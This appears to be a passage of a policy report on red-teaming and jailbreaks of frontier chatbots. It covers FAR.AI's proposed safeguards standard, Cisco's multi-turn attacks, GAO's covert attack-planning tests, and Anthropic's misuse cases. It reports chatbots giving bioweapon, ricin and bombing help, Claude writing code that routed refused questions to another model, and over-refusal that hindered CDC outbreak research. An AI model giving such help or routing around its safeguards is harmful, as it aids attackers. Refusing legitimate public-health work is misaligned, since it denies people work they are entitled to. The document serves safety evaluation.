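FAR.AI did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate or whether they would have helped someone who already had a textbook. Experts who reviewed the requests said some of the chemistry and explosives ones were close to legitimate work. The results show only that two widely available models gave detailed answers that their developers meant to block.

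### The proposed Minimal Standard

Timm and colleagues base a proposed *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* on these tests. A model meets it if its developer has put in place reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered example of the listed jailbreaks can reliably produce usable help with a cyberattack or a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet this standard.

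The researchers recommend several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. Developers should check requests and answers with separate filters, monitor the model's reasoning and internal activity, and train it not to let users override its safety rules. They should also test combinations of jailbreaks, since a model that resists each one alone may fail against several together.

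The best argument for the standard is that all of these defences are public knowledge and more than one developer already uses such a layered system. A company has little excuse for failing against attacks that its competitors already block, even if nobody knows how to stop every jailbreak. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. However, Anthropic and OpenAI took more than a year to develop their current safeguards, so a company starting now may need time to catch up even if it copies published methods.

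The standard sets no limit on false refusals. The word "reliably" could also allow serious failures. If regulators adopted the leaderboard's 75% cutoff, a jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests would not count against a model, even though it might give a particular attacker all the information they needed.

FAR.AI describes the standard as a minimum. Version 1.0 covers only static attacks, which testers prepare in advance and do not change in response to the model's answers. The researchers left out adaptive attacks because they cost much more to run at scale, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models.

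### Why FAR.AI found nothing where the Institute succeeded

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although the Institute broke both. The main reason is probably that FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks. It spread its effort across several models and five fields, and used the same attacks on every model. The Institute's experts could concentrate on one system, see what failed and try something else. Six hours of adaptive testing can be more effective than 1,500 prepared attempts.

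The tests also differed in form. FAR.AI sent messages through the developers' ordinary paid interfaces and graded the replies. It gave the models no tools and did not let them work through long tasks, so its results could not include attacks that depend on a long sequence of actions. The Institute's jailbreaks, by contrast, extended to agent tasks.

The choice of field explains less of the difference in results. The Institute's results for the OpenAI models concerned cybersecurity, and its result for Fable 5 probably did too, but FAR.AI also tested cyberattacks and found nothing. FAR.AI did not use a stricter definition either. The Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every request OpenAI supplied, so it would probably have passed a 75% test on similar questions.

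Timing may explain some of the difference. The Institute tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 before their release, and OpenAI changed the safeguards after hearing the results. FAR.AI tested the public versions and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either. Anthropic may have benefited from earlier contact with FAR.AI, which Cunningham and colleagues thank for red-teaming versions of their classifiers. If that red-teaming covered some of the same components, Anthropic would have had a chance to prepare for the later tests.

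FAR.AI's zeros are therefore reassuring mainly about attackers who collect known techniques and try them on one model after another. These attackers will find Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol difficult to jailbreak, but for anything other than biology they can switch to Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. An expert jailbreaker has less reason to switch. At $520 an hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's largest bounty, the six hours the Institute spent on GPT-5.5 would have cost about $3,100, less than a quarter of the minimum cost FAR.AI calculated for the strongest models.

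## Biological-weapons help: outside tests and real accounts

How hard red-teamers must work to break a safeguard matters only if the safeguard stops people who make no special effort. In April and July 2026, two newspaper investigations described dangerous biological answers that chatbots had given to scientists and ordinary users, often without a jailbreak. In September, Anthropic reported five cases of researchers who had used Claude for work that could also serve a weapons programme. These accounts are good evidence that safeguards failed or did not apply, but much weaker evidence that anyone came closer to having a weapon.

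### Answers that needed no jailbreak

Biosecurity experts shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with The New York Times for its article *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Some of the most worrying answers followed direct requests. A scientist in the American Midwest asked Google's Deep Research tool for a step-by-step protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and it produced an 8,000-word response. He found errors in the response but thought it could still significantly help someone who meant harm.

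Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, tested the three leading chatbots. Claude gave him a recipe for a new toxin adapted from a cancer drug, and Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock industries. ChatGPT first refused to model how biological material spreads through the air, on the grounds that the result would be too easy to misuse, but then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city. Esvelt usually presented himself as a scientist, but some of his examples involved a simple jailbreak in which he invented another identity.

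David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company in the summer of 2025. It explained how to make a well-known pathogen resist treatment and how to release it for the most casualties, including points he had not thought to ask about. Relman said the company then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Companies hire people like him to find such failures before release, so the chatbot's answer did not in itself mean the company had broken a commitment. A confidentiality agreement prevents Relman from naming the company, so outsiders cannot compare how it responded with what its safety framework says.

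The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the Journal's investigation to 25 July. Pearl (2026) notes in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that the Journal strongly implied these were real users, not testers. OpenAI said that most of the questions concerned poisons.

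Some of the other questions were about mass-casualty weapons. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary, describes requests from early 2026 about spreading pathogens through the air and altering the measles virus to defeat the vaccine. ChatGPT gave instructions in both cases. It also gave detailed instructions to a user who asked how to make ricin, a potent poison. According to Antena 3's *WSJ*, that user then wrote about a plan to kill their parents.

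OpenAI employees described some of the instructions as simple enough for a high-school biology student. Digital Trends reports that experts in biology and terrorism later read some of the conversations and judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the police, even about the user who had mentioned killing their parents.

Press accounts differ on how many people got help. Glavcom's *ChatGPT видавав інструкції зі створення біозброї сотням користувачів*, a Ukrainian report, says ChatGPT gave instructions to hundreds of users. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says hundreds asked and some received step-by-step guides. The second account fits the reviewers' findings better, since they objected to only some of the answers. The total also excludes anyone OpenAI didn't notice. People asked Claude, Gemini and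 Grok similar questions, but Mediafax reports that insiders could not tell whether these were real attempts to make weapons or tests of the chatbots.

No special technique appears in any of these accounts, so most of the ChatGPT cases were probably plain requests that the safeguards failed to stop. In one respect that is worse than a jailbreak, because the attacker needs no extra effort, whereas Anthropic could argue that a skilled attacker needs dozens of hours to get past its classifiers.

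### Answers that took a jailbreak

The New York Times also tried what it called a standard jailbreaking approach on ChatGPT. The chatbot then discussed details of a lethal virus that Esvelt had used in a 2023 demonstration for White House officials. OpenAI replied that it regularly monitors for such vulnerabilities. A failure against a known technique reflects worse on a developer than a failure against a new one, because the developer has had time to defend against it.

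Researchers at Cisco obtained potentially dangerous biological answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges by gradually steering each conversation past the model's restrictions. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected against a sufficiently persistent user. OpenAI had reason to expect this result because it had found in its own tests by 2024 that extended questioning could draw out increasingly dangerous biological guidance.

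Cisco's five-turn result probably measures something different from the hours of expert work that the UK AI Security Institute needed to jailbreak one model for biological misuse. Cisco's researchers succeeded if they got one potentially dangerous answer, even if it was wrong or they couldn't get another. Someone making a weapon would need a method that kept working over many questions.

Constantin (2026), in the headline of *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, adds that success rates "hit 88%". That number matches the highest result in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report published two months earlier that covered harmful content in general and was not about biological weapons. Conley and Chang tested 15 models with 30,090 single messages and 6,986 attacks that could run over several turns, and scored each attack as a success or a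 failure. Single messages worked best for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice.

| Model | Success rate with one message | Success rate over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The 88.3% rate is for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which was not among the three chatbots in the five-turn finding. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model's rate fell to 43.5% when Cisco turned on its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Conley and Chang say they tested the models without the content filters that a finished product may have, so their rates do not show whether a biological classifier would have stopped an answer. Their results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro show that a test with single messages can make a model look much safer than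 it is.

Cisco has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells AI Defense, a product that checks what goes into and comes out of a company's chatbots. Customers have more reason to buy it if the models' own safeguards fail. That is a reason to have someone else grade the biological answers, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### Researchers who went around the safeguards

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes working scientists who used Claude from countries where the company does not offer it, in some cases through resellers. Some disguised the purpose of their research, but Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

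| Research | What Claude did | What Anthropic's classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | Edited research write-ups after Anthropic's first round of bans | Blocked the original requests for help with a grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text, over thousands of messages | Blocked such work on stronger models, which left the researcher with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
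| How poxviruses evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application on Opus 5 in about an hour | Let it through |
| A collection of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | Helped build both | Let most of it through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and wrote progress reports that kept the agents' identities vague | Let most of it through |

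The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network, and told the authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent sensitive questions elsewhere, after the operator presented the job as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

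This case poses a problem for any company that judges its safeguards in isolation. Anthropic's classifier worked as intended, but the scientists could still get an answer from a model with weaker protection.

The poxvirus and toxin cases involved neither a jailbreak nor a malfunction. Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep beginners from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The poxvirus application proposed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. The toxin researchers described mostly medical aims, and the compounds they studied do not spread from person to person. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that developers should offer their models' strongest biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

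The headline of the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* fits these five cases only loosely. As the article explains, Anthropic was uncertain what the researchers were trying to do. In three of the cases, it stopped the work only by banning accounts, after Claude had already helped. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases it had. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

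### Is a dangerous-looking answer uplift?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the Times that the experts' conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found that Esvelt's Gemini conversations were harmless and that the information in them was public. Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. Pearl's article similarly suggests that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models.

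This reply is convincing for a single fact that anyone can look up, but less so for a long protocol. Someone working from public sources has to find the right papers, choose between conflicting methods and notice which steps the papers leave out. A chatbot that does this correctly provides uplift even if every sentence has a public source. OpenAI's own tiers reflect this difference, because they depend on whether a non-specialist could easily have found the help and whether it is accurate enough for troubleshooting. To test the companies' reply, independent experts would have to compare the chatbot's answers with what a person without AI could assemble in the same time.

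The Times showed the conversations to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack. He said experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus, but he too worried about experienced people using AI.

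Other specialists worry more about beginners. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Seventy percent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main danger was that AI would make such work easier for less skilled people and states.

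A transcript cannot settle this disagreement, because expert reviewers may misjudge how much an answer would help someone else. They can see which steps are correct and fill in what is missing, so they may overrate its usefulness to a beginner. They may also underrate an answer because they already know the material and overlook how much time it would save another person.

Uplift is hard to establish even when there is a real suspect. Police in Gujarat, India, arrested a physician whom they accused of trying to extract ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google searches that used AI. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, he had looked for information already available online. The case is evidence that people accused of planning attacks consult chatbots. To establish uplift,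 investigators would also have to show that the advice got him further than he would have without it.

### A trial with 153 beginners

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory, where staff gave them safety training but no technical guidance.

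The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

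This result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people succeeded in either group. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

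Other results favoured AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner at this task. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four main tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

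That estimate is for one task, and an attacker has to complete many. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The trial showed no such effect on the core sequence, but only nine people completed it.

The participants' experience helps explain why the models did not help more. The models gave usable instructions for cell culture, but for the DNA task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Participants who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. According to the Times, ChatGPT had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory protocols. The trial suggests that such scores can greatly overstate what a beginner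 will achieve in a lab.

The models in the trial ran without their safety classifiers, so the result roughly estimates how much a jailbreak that completely defeated those classifiers would have helped a beginner in mid-2025. The control group had no AI, so the comparison is close to the one in OpenAI's definition of High, where the baseline is the tools of 2021.

The trial cannot show how much the models of 2026 would help the same people. Its participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 a few days before the end. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be an appropriate estimate of worst-case risk, partly because newer biology tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using AI. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully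 help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give this assurance for its current models.

The trial also did not test trained biologists, the people Kuhn and Palacios worry about. It left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and turning a virus into a weapon. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The forum had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before the work began. The larger problem is that the models it tested are old.

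### The cost of refusing too much

Developers could prevent more of these answers by refusing more questions about biology. The Journal reported that OpenAI executives were reluctant to do so because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the models. Anthropic has accepted more unnecessary refusals in biology, and its restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

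Refusing to answer questions about how a pathogen spreads or causes disease does the most damage during an outbreak, because a delay can lead to deaths. That is also when such questions are most likely to be legitimate.

But the CDC example supports better access for known institutions more than it supports weaker safeguards for everyone. The CDC is a government agency, so a developer could verify its staff in advance. Esvelt recommends that companies withhold a wider range of biological information from the public and share it with approved users. If such a programme had already included the CDC, its researchers could have avoided the refusals without anonymous users getting the same help.

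Verification works less well for the scientists in Anthropic's report. Several were affiliated with credible institutions, and Anthropic worried about their work partly because of which institutions those were. A trusted-access programme would have to decide which governments and laboratories to trust, and it would still rely on scientists to describe their research honestly. It could also exclude legitimate scientists at small laboratories or in countries where the company does not operate.

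When newer models refuse a question, they can also direct people to older ones. When the Times asked Claude about a microbe that threatens crops, Claude refused and suggested an earlier version, which described the conditions the microbe would need to destroy thousands of acres. Sanderford said that Anthropic offers the older models deliberately because they are less likely to provide harmful information. That is sensible if the older model can provide much less of it, but in this case the older model answered the question that the newer one had refused.

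### What the companies did and what they had promised

The evidence does not show that xAI broke its December 2025 promise of a low answer rate on a biology and chemistry test. Cisco's 88.3% figure for Grok came from a different test, and most of that test's questions may have had nothing to do with weapons.

Google told the Times that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol. This goes further than its framework, which says only that Google "may" update safeguards in response to incidents. The Times also cites a report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological prompts. The framework sets no minimum refusal rate, so Google could reject that criticism and still comply.

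Anthropic's actions fit its policy fairly well. Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls and threat intelligence among its protections against known weapons. The classifiers blocked the chikungunya request and kept the bird flu researcher on weaker models, where the company estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical. The policy did not require Anthropic to block the toxin research, because the policy focuses on catastrophic weapons. The access controls worked less well than the classifiers, as people in countries that Anthropic does not serve used Claude for weeks, and one operator returned within days of a ban.

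OpenAI has the most to explain. Its framework required safeguards against misuse because it treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. Finding and banning the users fits the framework's provision for usage monitoring. But if ChatGPT gave accurate instructions to people who just asked, the model's refusals were not robust. Under the framework, OpenAI should respond to such evidence by reviewing whether its safeguards are still sufficient. OpenAI told the Journal that it keeps improving its safeguards, but we can't tell from that statement whether it held such a review or what it concluded.

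The Decoder also reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025, although employees kept finding problematic answers. If that rating was the High designation, the extra safeguards would no longer have been mandatory for GPT-5. OpenAI applies the High designation to the later GPT-5.6, so it either restored the designation or had lowered a different internal rating.

OpenAI's decision not to contact the police does not appear to break its safety framework, which provides for external reports only where the law or a voluntary commitment calls for them. The company handles threats against other people separately. According to Glavcom, its staff review such conversations, and it may inform the police in some cases. A user who obtains instructions for a poison and then writes about killing their parents seems a clear candidate for this review. The safety framework would hardly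 apply, because OpenAI wrote it for mass-casualty disasters.

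## The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests

Developers wrote their safety frameworks for catastrophes, but most people who plan an attack choose simpler weapons than pathogens. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether four popular chatbots would help with a bombing or an attack on the power grid, and all four eventually did. The developers' frameworks don't specify how well a model must resist such requests.

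### Four platforms and two scenarios

GAO chose two scenarios with the help of experts, a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini as the most-used platforms at the time. GAO randomly assigned two of them to each scenario and calls them only Platforms A to D. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and did not tell the developers. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), they ran the experiment once on each platform.

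Every platform resisted at some point. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that both explosives platforms refused at first and that one of the grid platforms refused to explain how to get the necessary materials. The investigators overcame this resistance with common techniques for bypassing safeguards. Each of the four platforms took less than 12 hours to provide information that could help someone carry out an attack, including a method and a specific target. The two explosives platforms also gave an exact date and time.

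The 12 hours cover the work on a whole plan, so they do not show how long it took to get past the safeguards. They are therefore hard to compare with the six hours the UK AI Security Institute took to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. GAO also warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which chatbot gave which answers. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO feared disclosure would help others repeat the experiments. This is a good reason to withhold the prompts but a weaker reason to withhold the names, because readers already know that all four platforms failed. Without the names, outsiders cannot compare a company's reply with what its product did.

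### How sound the plans were

GAO checked the answers through research, site visits and interviews with experts. A bomb squad commander reviewed one set of instructions and confirmed that the device would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes an interview in which Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said experts also confirmed that the grid attacks would have an effect. The investigators changed some checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. GAO called the plans "largely viable", but it assessed only whether the information could help with planning, and an attack could still fail for many other reasons.

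Some maps in the plans were inaccurate, some answers overlooked physical barriers, and one proposed date did not match a scheduled event. Only the explosives platforms gave exact dates, so the wrong date must have come from one of them. Walsh nevertheless told Cybernews that both were "free of hallucinations", the false statements that AI models sometimes present as fact. He may have meant only the instructions for the device. An attacker could find and correct a wrong date fairly easily, so this mistake does little to make the plan less dangerous.

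It is less clear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers but also used outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution from the rest. GAO referred the company to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

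The dangerous answers GAO obtained are enough to show that the safeguards failed, but not that a beginner could have produced the same plan. Someone with less experience might not have known what to ask next or which answers to distrust. In the 2025 biology trial, beginners often could not spot the models' errors, and some of GAO's experts may have supplied the kind of judgment those beginners lacked.

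### The missing comparison with a search engine

GAO acknowledges that the information was not new. It says the danger is that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". If that is right, the chatbots gave considerable uplift even though every fact was already public.

But GAO did not measure how long the work would take without AI, so the "weeks or months" figure is a judgment that can't be checked against evidence in the study. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

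A fairly simple experiment could measure how much the chatbots added. GAO could give several teams the same scenarios, a search engine and 12 hours, then have experts grade their plans and those of several teams using AI, without knowing which were which. Each group would need several teams because people differ in skill. Until someone does this, GAO's study is good evidence of what the chatbots would say, but it reveals little about how much they added.

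GAO also acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results did not support comparisons between platforms. If each attempt had only an even chance of success, all four would still succeed one time in 16. The study therefore shows that a user could get through on each platform at least once, but gives only a rough idea of how often that would happen. Random assignment kept investigators from choosing which platform got which scenario, but with two platforms in each group, it could do little else.

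Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the models GAO tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. All four companies had introduced newer models by the time GAO published its results on 18 November 2026. Some of the names also cover several versions. "Claude 4", for example, could mean the Claude Opus 4 of May 2025 or a model released many months later with different safeguards.

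### What the companies replied

Each company told GAO it had strengthened its safeguards since the tests. Google stressed that GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) said it had improved every layer of its technology and that its models refuse criminal requests "even when that intent is hidden". Such refusals would address a weakness in its safety framework, whose heightened safeguards depend on recognising a user's intent.

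FAR.AI's tests included explosives, so they offer an independent check on some of these claims. A few months after GAO's tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still cheap to jailbreak on explosives, though SpaceXAI has since released a newer model and may have fixed the problem. The same prepared attacks failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives some support to Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims.

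OpenAI took the requests behind 325 of the responses it had reviewed and reran them on GPT-6 Astra, its newer model. IBTimes UK reports that Astra generally refused more often and gave more safe alternatives. Nobody independently verified this comparison.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the replay is an easier test than the original. The investigators wrote those requests for an older model. If Astra had refused one, they could have rephrased it or tried another approach, but a replay moves on to the next request. Astra could also refuse more requests overall and still give the most useful answers. If ten of the 325 responses contained most of the dangerous information, a model could refuse 300 requests and still provide all ten. OpenAI could make the result more informative by letting outside testers test Astra from scratch and counting how many of the most useful answers they obtain.

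Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). In its October letter, Anthropic asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and perhaps improve its safeguards.

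A developer can reasonably ask to see the conversation that exposed a specific weakness, because it can hardly fix the weakness otherwise. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, and FedScoop describes a discussion with one company about more than 300 prompts. GAO can share such material privately without publishing instructions for attackers.

### What happened to the accounts

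One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether they did so as a safety measure or by error. Scripps News reports that both grid platforms removed material, which would mean that the suspended account was used in one of the explosives tests. The other explosives platform had refused some requests, but apparently neither suspended an account nor removed any chat history.

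A person who has already saved a plan keeps it even if the developer later suspends the account or deletes part of the conversation. Developers expect to catch biological attackers over weeks of use, but GAO's investigators needed less than a day. To prevent this kind of attack through monitoring, a company would have to review suspicious conversations within hours and probably alert the police when it found a credible threat.

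### Which rules cover a bomb or a power station

None of the four companies' frameworks has a capability threshold for conventional explosives, because the published weapons thresholds cover only CBRN weapons. SpaceXAI's framework does refer to weapons of mass destruction, a term that in US criminal law includes ordinary bombs, but the company may be using the term in its more common sense, which excludes such bombs.

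A model that could break into an electrical grid operator's computers might reach OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds, but the physical attacks in GAO's tests would not count towards them, even if they caused the same blackout.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which is broad enough to include both scenarios. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people. But the framework uses capability tiers to turn this definition into specific requirements, and no tier describes help with a bomb. A model could therefore contribute to a disaster that OpenAI counts as severe without reaching a threshold that requires stronger safeguards.

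The companies deal with conventional attacks mainly through usage policies, the rules that customers must follow. OpenAI's policies, revised in October 2025, ban terrorism and the development or purchase of weapons, including conventional ones. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bans work on high-yield explosives and attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Google's policy bans content that facilitates terrorism.

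These policies tell users what they may not do and allow the company to restrict or close their accounts. They do not commit the company to testing how easily someone can get bomb-making help, meeting a minimum standard of resistance, or fixing a jailbreak by a certain date. Developers do train their models to refuse such requests, as GAO's investigators found. But if those refusals fail, outsiders have no published standard for judging the failure.

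GAO's findings therefore show fewer broken promises than the headlines suggest. Anthropic had explicitly said that its ASL-3 safeguards were not meant to prevent misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, so a jailbreak for explosives would not show that it had missed that standard. The same technique might also work for biology, where the frameworks would apply, but GAO did not test this. A developer that receives GAO's prompts should try them on biological requests too, since this would take little extra work.

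### The case for keeping frameworks narrow

The main reason to concentrate on biological and chemical weapons is the scale of the possible harm. Unlike a bomb, a contagious pathogen can spread around the world. Developers have a limited number of expert testers, so it makes sense to use them where a failure could do the most damage. The focus seems to work, since the UK AI Security Institute found one model far harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests.

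Classifiers for conventional attacks would also be hard to design. A biological classifier can screen for a fairly specialised set of subjects, but planning a conventional attack involves many questions about travel, buildings or public events that are harmless on their own. Blocking them would make a chatbot much less useful, and an attacker could still find most of the answers with a search engine.

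Society also has other protections against conventional attacks. *A Weak First Lock* argues that the importance of GAO's result depends on the defences behind the chatbot, but says most of them are unfinished. Police and bomb squads have long experience with explosives and may still stop someone a chatbot has helped, but they have less time if the attacker can produce a plan in a day.

### The case for including conventional attacks

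Conventional attacks do less damage than a pandemic, but far more people could attempt them. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen have used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. These cases show that people with violent plans use AI for weapons that no capability threshold covers, though they do not establish how much difference AI made.

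As with biological risk, multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm can show what the disagreement depends on. Every number below is invented.

| Invented case | Serious attempts a year | Added chance of success from AI | Deaths per successful attack | Expected extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | 500 | 2% | 20 | 200 |
| Pandemic pathogen | 10 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
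| Pandemic pathogen, smaller effect of AI | 10 | 0.001% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

With the first estimate for the pathogen, a biological attack accounts for most of the expected deaths. If AI adds only a tenth as much to the attacker's chance of success, conventional attacks become the larger risk. Nobody knows the figures well enough to choose between these cases. A society might also reasonably give extra weight to the pandemic, because it could overwhelm hospitals and governments as separate bombings would not.

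These uncertainties are a good reason to spend more on biological safeguards, but a poor one for publishing no standard for explosives. A developer could commit to regular outside testing, report the results and fix known jailbreaks promptly, without adopting the strict classifiers it uses for biology. Google DeepMind could extend its lower level for CBRN attacks to conventional attacks. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard includes explosives, which suggests testers can cover them alongside the larger threats.

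The strongest objection to a wider framework is that it might be weaker, because a serious biological failure could get less attention if a company had to report dozens of kinds of harm. Separate levels with different duties would reduce that problem, but they would also give the company more work and make it easier to assign an inconvenient failure to the lower level.

### Senator Hassan's proposals

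Senator Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who requested the study, will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027. She plans to devote one of its first hearings to the risks AI poses to homeland security and critical infrastructure. Hassan has called for developers to strengthen safeguards before releasing their models, update those safeguards regularly, and report illegal activity to law enforcement. According to Homeland Security News Wire, she also raised the possibility of requiring testing before release.

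Developers have not promised to test for conventional attacks. Mandatory testing would address that, but its value would depend on the rules. If models had to pass only a fixed set of prompts, developers could train them on similar prompts, and the models could still fail against a person who adapts. The law would also need to specify how much failure is acceptable, since expert testers have so far found ways through even the best safeguards. Legislators might get more from requiring developers to let outsiders test their models, publish a summary of the results and repeat the tests after major updates. That would fit Hassan's call for regular updates better than a single test before launch would.

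A duty to inform law enforcement could have mattered with the ChatGPT user who wrote about killing their parents. It would have been less useful in GAO's tests unless the companies had recognised the danger sooner. Congress would have to decide how strong the evidence must be before a company reports someone. If the standard is too low, police could receive many conversations from novelists, students and security researchers, and people might stop asking legitimate questions.

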